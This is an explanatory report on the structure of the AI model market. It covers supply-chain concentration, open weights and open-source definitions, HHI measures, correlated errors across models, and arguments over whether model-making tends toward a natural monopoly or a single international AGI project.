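# Several AI Providers or One: Competition, Open Standards, Frontier Regulation and the Release of Model Weights

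## What are the alternatives?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and supply them to everyone else, from people who use a chat assistant to banks, hospitals and ministries that build the models into their own software. Economists, competition lawyers and people who work on AI safety disagree about how these models should be supplied. Some want several strong companies whose products work together, with public rules for the most capable systems and some models free for anyone to download. Others expect a single provider, and a few would prefer one. A provider is a company or public body that trains AI models and supplies them to others. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

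### From chips to chatbots

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the industry as a stack of four layers. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds machines that TSMC needs. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) names these three firms and describes the layer as highly concentrated. The second layer is cloud computing, in which firms rent out servers to other businesses. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the leading providers, and the three largest cloud firms had 74 per cent of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The third layer is model training, in which a provider gathers and cleans data, then runs an enormous computation over it to produce a model. The top layer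 is applications, the products that people use.

A single request passes through all four layers. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke about AI, the application sends the request to a model (GPT-4, when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote), which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips from Nvidia and TSMC.

Some firms work at several layers. Google designs chips, rents out servers, holds huge amounts of data, trains models and sells applications. Others, such as OpenAI, depend on partners for the lower layers. Counting the firms at the model layer can therefore overstate how much competition there is, for example if ten model companies all rent from the same three clouds, whose owners all buy from one chip designer. The choice between several providers and one is mainly about the model layer, but the layers beneath limit how independent the providers can be.

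*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper on how investors responded when Chinese companies released strong models for free download, argues that a provider sells a service in which the model is one ingredient. The customer also pays for software that lets the model use tools and look things up, enough servers to meet demand at busy hours, and a contract with a company that takes responsibility for failures, none of which comes with a downloaded model. As evidence, the paper points to customers who keep paying several times what the same volume of text from a downloadable model would cost. This evidence is imperfect, since some of them may pay more because the closed model does their particular job better.

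### Weights, and what "open" means

During training, a computer adjusts a vast list of numbers, called weights, until the model becomes good at predicting its data. In Narechania and Sitaraman's example, a trained model gives a high probability to "and Jill" or "of spades" after the word "Jack", and a low one to "of rakes". Anyone with the weights, the program that runs them and enough hardware has the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

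The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers reach the model only through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Claude and the main GPT models work this way. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from a public library such as Hugging Face, and run or modify them. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi as examples. A company can offer both kinds. OpenAI sells closed models and also released open weights, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

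Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications that relied on GPT-3.5 faced costly migrations after OpenAI altered its API. A firm that instead runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep the same model for as long as it likes. But the developer also cannot take the weights back from someone it doesn't want using them.

Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it. To grant these freedoms, a developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent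 system. Very few developers publish all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the required account of the data. A Swiss public consortium did release weights, data and training code together. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open weights and open source, because Nvidia publishes a good part of the data but not all of it.

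Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, calls the Open Source Initiative's definition terrible because it lets developers keep training data secret, and he considers that data a neural network's source code. The initiative answers in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that researchers who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. Each side seems right about a different use, since a company can adapt a model from its weights, but an auditor tracing the source of a bias needs the data. Access to the weights is what matters for who can run a powerful model and whether anyone can stop them.

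### Standards, switching and entry

An open standard is a published technical specification that any firm may implement, so that different firms' products work together. For example, a person with a Gmail address can email a colleague whose employer runs its own mail server, because both systems follow the same public rules. Signal and Telegram users cannot message each other in this way. In AI, a standard might cover how a program sends requests to a model, or how a model connects to a calendar or a database.

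A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by moving to another provider. When someone changes banks, for example, it includes the time spent redirecting a salary and standing payments. In cloud computing, Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses for which even a twenty per cent discount would not justify a move, and some cloud firms charge "egress fees" to customers who take their data elsewhere. A company that has spent a year testing its software against one AI model faces similar costs if it moves to a rival's better model.

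However, switching costs may also help keep competing providers in business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that in a market with several model providers and no obstacle to switching, the providers undercut each other until none earns anything from its customers, and they leave the market. But real providers differ in what they offer, which somewhat reduces the pressure to cut prices. Still, the model suggests it may be hard to have both frictionless switching and a lasting group of strong rivals.

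A contestable market is one that new firms can enter and customers can leave, however few firms serve it now. If a village has only one bakery, but the shop next door is empty and the next town is ten minutes away, the baker cannot charge much more than one with competitors would. The OECD regards contestability as the critical question about AI markets, more than their concentration at any one moment. Its three conditions for contestability are limited gatekeeping, low switching costs, and no conduct by leading firms that shuts others out. Unlike a baker, who can sell the oven if the shop fails, an AI developer cannot resell a failed training run, and the OECD counts these sunk costs among the features of the model layer that put competition at risk.

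### Two pictures and four choices

One alternative is a market in which several strong providers compete at the frontier, their products follow shared standards, public authorities regulate the most capable systems, and customers can choose between closed and open-weight models. An insurer might send its hardest legal questions to a closed frontier model, run an open-weight model on its own servers for confidential medical records, and replace either one when a better model appears. In a survey Mozilla published in 2026, half of the developers already used both open and closed models.

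Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, take the idea much further. They propose using thousands of models rather than a single do-everything assistant. "Judge" programs would rate the models on qualities such as factual accuracy, and "router" programs would send each question to the model that suits it best. The proposal is a position paper, and most of the researchers work at Martian, a company with a commercial interest in routing.

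With a single provider, one organisation supplies the frontier models and everyone else depends on it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the reasoning that many investors and AI companies have followed: the largest training run produces the dominant system, the cost of the next run prices out competitors, and the winner gets a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. The paper rejects this forecast and argues that models have become a commodity. Others think model-making is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more.

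Each picture combines answers to four questions: how many providers there are, whether their products share open standards, how governments regulate frontier models, and whether weights are open. The answers could quite easily be combined in other ways.

One company could supply all frontier AI in a country, much as a single utility might supply its electricity. A regulator would approve its prices and new releases, and the company would have to follow a published API specification and publish each model's weights two years after launch. It would have no competitors at the frontier, but customers who disliked its terms could use a two-year-old model instead, which would limit what the company could charge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also treats open-weight models as a change in what customers can do if they turn the provider down.

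Another possibility is a market with five providers of about equal strength and no regulator. All five keep their weights private, and each uses its own formats for tools, stored conversations and fine-tuning. Despite the number of firms, a hospital that has built its records system around one provider would have to rebuild it to switch, so after the first contract it deals with something close to a monopolist. This hospital could well be worse off on price and freedom to leave than a customer of the regulated monopoly.

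The four choices affect one another. Open standards make it easier to switch providers, published weights give new firms a model to build on, and a costly licensing rule may keep small firms out. Governments can also combine them. Narechania and Sitaraman propose, among other tools, interoperability rules for private providers and a "public option", a publicly run service alongside the private ones.

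### A company that wins and a project that governments create

A single provider could emerge in two ways, and writers often apply arguments about one to the other. A company might win the market through better products, more capital and the purchase of rivals. It would answer to its shareholders and still be subject to competition law, and a newcomer could still try to replace it unless somebody prohibited that. Or governments might set up a single project by law or treaty and bar everyone else from competing.

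Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an unusually concrete design for such a project. The United States and eight other countries would found it, and members would ban frontier training runs outside it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough for most decisions, but major ones, such as releasing weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. The design is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that governments founded to own the global satellite communications system. Forethought's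 *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the usual ones, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will use AGI mostly for commerce and less for war or science.

Some arguments about a single provider apply differently to a centralised project than to a company that has won the market. The 2026 note values a monopoly chiefly because a developer with no permitted rival could pause for months at a dangerous moment. A company that has merely won the market has no such assurance, and may keep hurrying for fear of the next entrant. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expects a centralised project to get the highest grade of government protection against theft, which a private monopolist might not receive. The complaint that monopolists overcharge also fits a profit-seeking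 company better than a project whose owners could tell it to sell cheaply. But the 2024 note argues persuasively that a project's leaders could more easily drop a promise to serve the public widely, because competition would not force them to keep it. The note also concerns a single *Western* project, which would still have to race against China. "One provider" may mean one in the world or one in each bloc, and the argument that a monopoly could pause is much weaker if each bloc has its own.

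There are hybrids too. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines AGI companies with shareholders all over the world, working under rules set by a host government. In the version with one lead company, governments could help it win by subsidizing it, limiting rivals' access to chips, and exempting it from competition law. The company would be formally private but partly a creation of the state. Bostrom doesn't take a side between this version and one with several companies.

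### The main camps

Antimonopoly scholars such as Narechania and Sitaraman hold that a handful of firms already control too much of the supply chain, and want rules in place before the damage occurs. *It’s Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* goes further and calls the visible competition "largely an illusion". Defenders of current competition disagree. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that the industry is highly innovative despite having few players, and argue that some market power helps to pay for innovation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* finds neither lasting market power nor demonstrable harm so far. Advocates of a centralised project worry more about accidents, theft and races between states than about prices, and Forethought's 2026 case for such a project is openly tentative. Supporters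 of open weights want powerful models in many hands. They include the Open Source Initiative, which backed calls for more open American models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), and the companies behind a July 2026 open letter, which OpenAI signed late, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Supporters of testing before release can accept many providers or one, but want evidence of what a frontier model can do before outsiders get it. They press hardest for this when developers plan to release weights, because no one can recall weights once they have been downloaded. Some organisations belong to more than one camp. The Mozilla Foundation co-published the report behind *It’s Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, and Mozilla is also among the keenest promoters of open models.

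## How many independent AI providers are there today?

Dozens of companies now train language models, but they buy from the same few suppliers, some of them share investors, and their models often make the same mistakes.

### How to measure concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. It ranges from close to 0 for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with 25 per cent each give an index of 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one of the four has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, the index is 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200.

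Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For the market with one giant, the result is 1.9, so that market is about as concentrated as one with two equal firms.

In the United States, a market with an index above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated under the merger guidelines of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. Until 2023 the thresholds were looser, at 2,500 and 200 points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The second Trump administration kept the stricter version, The Global Legal Post reports. If two of the four equal firms merged, the index would rise from 2,500 to 3,750, far past both the old and new limits.

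### The OECD's count

In a brief of 24 June 2026, the OECD described the market for models as more dynamic than the rest of the supply chain. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80 per cent, so performance that cost a dollar at the start cost a little over 20 cents at the end. Falling prices are expected under competition but do not prove it, because even a monopolist usually cuts prices somewhat when its costs fall.

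The brief also counts the developers on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a customer can buy at each price. To build it, researchers collect list prices from the websites of cloud companies that sell access to models. These companies charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and their rates differ for text the model reads and text it writes. OECD's *AIKoD data* combines the two rates by assuming that three-quarters of the tokens are input. A model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens therefore gets a combined price of $4 per million. The researchers adjust the price for reasoning models, because customers also pay for intermediate text they never see. They then give each model a quality score from several public benchmarks and look for the cheapest model at each level of quality.

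Suppose model A scores 90 and costs $10, model B scores 70 and costs $1, and model C scores 65 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B scores higher and costs less. The number of developers with a model on the frontier has grown from 2 to 8 over the past three years, and a place on it lasts only a few months.

A developer can be one of the eight on the line without making one of the most capable models. B is on it with a score of 70, but a customer who needs a 90 can choose only A. The line also does not account for sales, so a company with a good cheap model and hardly any customers counts as much as the market leader. The data leave out models that are not on public sale, and they probably miss some Chinese and very new providers. The first omission matters more as developers hold back their strongest systems. The brief mentions Anthropic's Mythos models, which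 went only to a select group of companies. Finally, the price is per token, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than a chat assistant does, so the cost of a task may rise while the index falls.

### Shares by developer, use and country

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the HHI to measure concentration across the whole AI supply chain, from models to the minerals in chips. The table gives the indices most relevant to the number of providers, along with the number of equal shares that would produce each index.

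| What the index measures | Period | HHI | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by provider | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud computing, by firm | 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by firm | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
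| Advanced chip packaging, by firm | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The first two rows both describe competition between model companies, and both are far below 1,800, but one is more than twice the other. The developer index is based on the number of models each organisation produced, whether or not anyone uses them. It also defines "frontier" broadly, with 164 such models in the 2025 sample.

The second row measures use on OpenRouter, a platform that lets software send requests to many companies' models. The largest provider there had 19 per cent and no other reached 16. Even a merger of the top two would leave the index just short of 1,800, though the agencies have a separate test for merged firms with more than 30 per cent of a market. The figures cover only part of the market, because OpenRouter does not record what people do in ChatGPT's own app or what a bank buys directly from a model company.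 Its customers have also chosen a service designed for easy switching, so their use is probably more spread out than everyone else's. Chinese developers accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on the platform that July, a share that may not hold for hospitals and ministries.

Shares of revenue could look very different again. If one provider handles 100 billion tokens at 50 cents per million and another handles 20 billion at $10 per million, the first has 83 per cent of the use but the second has 80 per cent of the revenue. The OECD says that data on market shares are hard to obtain, and neither its brief nor Akimitsu's paper gives revenue shares for model companies. This gap is serious because revenue pays for the next training run.

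The result reverses when the models are grouped by country. American and Chinese organisations produce nearly all the models in the sample, and the index by nationality rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, so it may well change. In 2025, the last full year, China had 79 of the 164 models and the United States had 68, which gives an index a little over 4,000, more than twice the American threshold. For a government in Europe or Africa that worries about being cut off by a foreign state, the number of supplier countries is probably more relevant, and there are about two.

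Estimates of cloud concentration vary with the year and the source. The OECD puts the three largest firms' share at 74 per cent for 2023, and Akimitsu puts it at 63 per cent for 2025. Three firms with 74 per cent between them produce an index of at least 1,825, above the American line for a highly concentrated market, while three firms with 63 per cent can produce an index as low as 1,323, which is only moderately concentrated. The two figures come from different researchers, who may have drawn the boundaries of the market differently, so they are weak evidence that the three leaders lost eleven points in two years.

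Akimitsu also cites other economists' warning that a high index does not by itself show market power. A firm may have a large share because it is better. A low index does not rule out market power either, because a hospital that has built its records system around one of five providers still depends heavily on that provider.

### Shared suppliers and shared investors

There are far fewer alternatives further down the supply chain. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Akimitsu gives a more recent figure of 86 per cent for a single firm's share of the market for AI chips. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Competition law cannot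 do much about this because, as Akimitsu notes, a merger review cannot create a second maker of these machines. Governments that want one have to use subsidies and trade policy.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, concludes that a variety of models can coexist with concentrated power over infrastructure. How much this matters to a customer depends on what goes wrong. If a cloud region fails, every model running there stops within minutes, whoever trained it. If an earthquake halted chip production in Taiwan, existing data centres would keep running, but over the following months providers would be unable to expand or replace worn-out hardware. Having five providers instead of one would help a great deal if one company went bankrupt, raised its prices or withdrew a product, but it would not help with either infrastructure failure if all five used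 the same cloud region and the same chip factory.

Some of these companies also own parts of others. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and both labs rent servers from their investors. FTC staff examined these partnerships in a 2025 study, including how they affect access to inputs such as computing power. The deals gave the cloud companies equity and rights to a share of revenue, and committed the labs to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud.

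A hospital that uses Anthropic's Claude and keeps Google's Gemini as a backup has models from two companies, but Google is an investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Google therefore has somewhat less reason to compete for the hospital's business, since it gains a little even if the hospital chooses Claude. It may also learn how much computing power Anthropic is buying. But the labs needed the money, and without such investments there might have been fewer frontier developers to compete with the cloud companies' own models. The deals seem to have increased the number of providers while making them less independent.

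### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a customer can use three providers, and each one fails on 10 per cent of requests, through either an outage or a wrong answer. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one request in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that half of each provider's failures come from a shared cause that makes all three fail at once. This cause accounts for failures on 5 per cent of requests. On the other 95 per cent, each provider must fail independently about 5.3 per cent of the time to bring its total to 10 per cent. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01 per cent. This is about fifty times as high as before, even though each provider's own failure rate is unchanged.

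A fourth provider would cut the joint failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent if failures were independent. With the shared cause, it would change almost nothing, because the rate can never go below 5 per cent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this kind of model to prove more generally that two groups of language models can have identical pairwise correlations but very different rates of joint failure. The pairwise correlations that researchers usually report therefore do not determine how often a larger group fails together.

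### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The theory began with the case where everyone uses exactly the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there are cases where each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both end up with worse hires than if neither had used it.

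A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms are each hiring one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. Each firm's own staff rank her first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent, while the algorithm ranks her first 52 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 18 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list, so one of them hires her 82 per cent of the time. If both use their own staff, the first firm hires her 50 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's independent list ranks her above the other remaining candidate 65 per cent of the time, so one of the firms hires her 82.5 per cent of the time overall. The second independent ranking adds more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. But neither firm has a reason to return to its own staff alone, because its chance of hiring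 her would fall from 41 per cent to 40.6 per cent if its rival kept using the algorithm.

The loss in this example is half a percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, however many firms and sources of advice there are, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach. That limit still allows a substantial loss, and the result requires every source of advice to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a shared algorithm is systematically wrong about some group of people, that condition fails, and the loss can be much greater.

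All this would matter little if models from different companies made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

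When two models both erred, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but also if they were accurate models from different companies. Accuracy seemed to matter more than having the same maker on HELM, but less on the Hugging Face leaderboard. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both erred, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

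They also simulated hiring, using 20 models to score real résumés against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. With 20 firms and independent lists, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates. Employers, however, found the strongest applicants most often when they all used the newest models, even though those models agreed with each other more.

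Random picking is a rather weak baseline for these comparisons because some questions are harder than others. If two pupils both miss the hardest question in an exam, that is no evidence that one copied from the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with Kim and colleagues' study, reanalysed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

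But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. The correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models to the sample. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

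When two models fail on the same question, a customer who wants a backup doesn't have one, whether the question is hard or the models share a flaw. The cause matters a lot for policy, though. An additional lab will also fail on questions that are simply hard, but if the existing labs share a flaw because they train on the same data, a lab that trains differently might avoid it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. To measure difficulty independently of the models, the study used labels that 100 people had already given each pair, and counted pairs on which people disagreed as difficult. Difficulty explained only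 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes, much as one converts the HHI into a number of equal firms. The formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, it gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The correlation is good evidence that the models share errors for reasons other than difficulty, although the sentences that confuse people may not be the ones that confuse a language model. The correct answer was the one most people gave, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

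Chen's experiments are closer to the case of a customer with many providers, and they include models from 2026. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, and a few faulty answer keys would change it. The best single model was wrong on about 16 per cent, so a customer who always knew which model to trust could in principle avoid two-thirds of those errors. But when Chen tried four automatic routers of the sort that Quirke and colleagues want to build, on a separate mix of questions, the best achieved 9 per cent of the possible gain, a result that could easily be chance.

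The format of the questions also affected how often models failed together. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together in ordinary work, where they aren't given options.

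Correlations between the same companies' models can differ widely between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, while *Response drift across frontier large language models* reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks.

The high correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is weaker evidence than it looks, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Even excellent and entirely separate forecasters would therefore have correlated errors. The low correlation in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) conflicts with the idea that the best models are the most alike, since Claude and Gemini did best in that comparison and the weaker models had a correlation of 0.90. But the low figure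 covers only one pair of models on a small set of tasks.

Many customers respond to this by asking several models and taking the majority answer, but that can be less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right.

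Another common precaution is to have one company's model check the work of another's. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families and counted how often both models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

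A simple calculation shows why the benefit is so small. If two models are each wrong a fraction p of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p) of the time. With p at 10 per cent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0 per cent. A customer who wants a second provider as a check would therefore often do better to choose the more accurate model than the one from the less familiar family.

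## Does the technology push the market toward one winner?

A market with dozens of AI developers can still end up with one. People who expect this give two main reasons. First, a model is very expensive to train but very cheap to run, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per answer. Second, a company whose AI speeds up its own research might get so far ahead that no competitor could catch up.

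### The cost of a second provider

Narechania made the argument from costs in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), before the work with Sitaraman. Goldstein and Salib treat the paper as representative of a wider literature that includes Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce. A company that sells a billion answers spends $1.01 on each, while one that sells a hundred billion spends two cents. The smaller company cannot match the larger one's price without losing money, so customers leave and its cost per answer rises further.

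This would make model-making a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could produce a given quantity at a lower total cost than two firms splitting it. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q1 and Q2 add up to Q.

Goldstein and Salib answer that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. With these figures, one firm that serves everybody spends $6 billion. Two firms that split the customers each spend $1 billion on training and $2.5 billion on answers, or $7 billion together. One firm can serve the market for less than two, so the industry still meets the test for a natural monopoly. Any product with a fixed cost, a constant cost per unit and no limit on output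 meets this test, including most software.

Goldstein and Salib argue that high fixed costs may not be enough to leave the market with one winner. Once a ping-pong ball factory is running at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build another factory more cheaply than the first firm could. This argument applies less well to AI, because a developer that runs short of capacity can copy its weights onto more servers without training the model again. Their case therefore depends on the extra cost of a second firm being small (about 17 per cent here) and on competition producing enough innovation to justify that cost.

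The same figures give a rough idea of how many providers could survive. If identical firms shared the $13 billion of revenue and the $5 billion of running costs, and each paid $1 billion for training, the market could support eight of them, because $8 billion would remain after running costs. But competition lowers prices, and if total revenue fell to $7 billion, only two firms could cover their costs.

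These sums look small compared with spending in 2026. The $1 billion was a guess, and it covers a single training run. To stay at the frontier, a company must also pay for experiments, researchers and the next run, and little of this spending depends on how many customers it has. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, which implies costs of nearly $21 billion in three months. It is unclear how much of that was fixed. If half was, splitting the same customers between two such firms would raise the total cost of serving them by 50 per cent.

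Goldstein and Salib think the labs lose money mainly because they invest so much in research and growth, not because earlier models failed to pay off. They may be right, but a lab would soon lose its place at the frontier if it stopped investing.

### Fast followers

A fast follower is a developer that matches the leader's earlier performance months later at much lower cost. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a clearly better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about $5 million.

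They expect this to continue, partly because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen as fast in the nineteenth century, a rival's second line would still have been wasteful in a sense, but the waste would have been trivial after a few years.

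At that rate, a $1 billion model still costs about $600 million to match after six months and $125 million after two years. A follower that matches the frontier within six months for a small fraction of what the leader spent must be saving money in some other way, for example by training on the leader's outputs.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. If that continues, and the cost of copying an existing model keeps halving every eight months, a company that copies the leader's model after eight months will pay half of what that model cost and a quarter of what the leader is spending on the next one. After sixteen months, it will pay a sixteenth of what the leader is spending at that point. The technology would then favour many low-cost followers and a shrinking number of leaders.

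Goldstein and Salib's other reason is that capability rises slowly with computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore have an error only about 12 per cent higher. Many customers would not notice the difference on a single question, but small differences compound over long tasks. If the leader's model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the follower's 98 per cent, the leader's will complete 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time and the follower's only 13 per cent. So followers probably limit prices much more for simple work than for the long, autonomous jobs that AI agents now do.

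Where followers do catch up, the leader can charge a high price only until then. Goldstein and Salib regard this as close to ideal. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics and showed that innovation needs enough competition to motivate firms and enough market power to reward them. About four firms at the frontier earn temporary profits, and a larger group close behind competes those profits away, which forces the leaders to innovate again.

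But followers can also catch up too fast. If a training run costs $5 billion and the lead lasts six months, the leader must earn at a rate of $10 billion a year above its running costs to recover the cost of the run. If followers catch up in three months, the rate rises to $20 billion a year. Investors who doubt this is possible won't pay for the run, and the frontier loses a competitor even though no monopolist drove it out.

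### User data and differences between products

A product has a network effect when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Growing a social network from 10 people to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, so a large network is much more attractive than a small one. Narechania describes a network effect in AI that works through data. The developer of a popular product collects more questions and reactions from users and trains on them, and the better model attracts more users.

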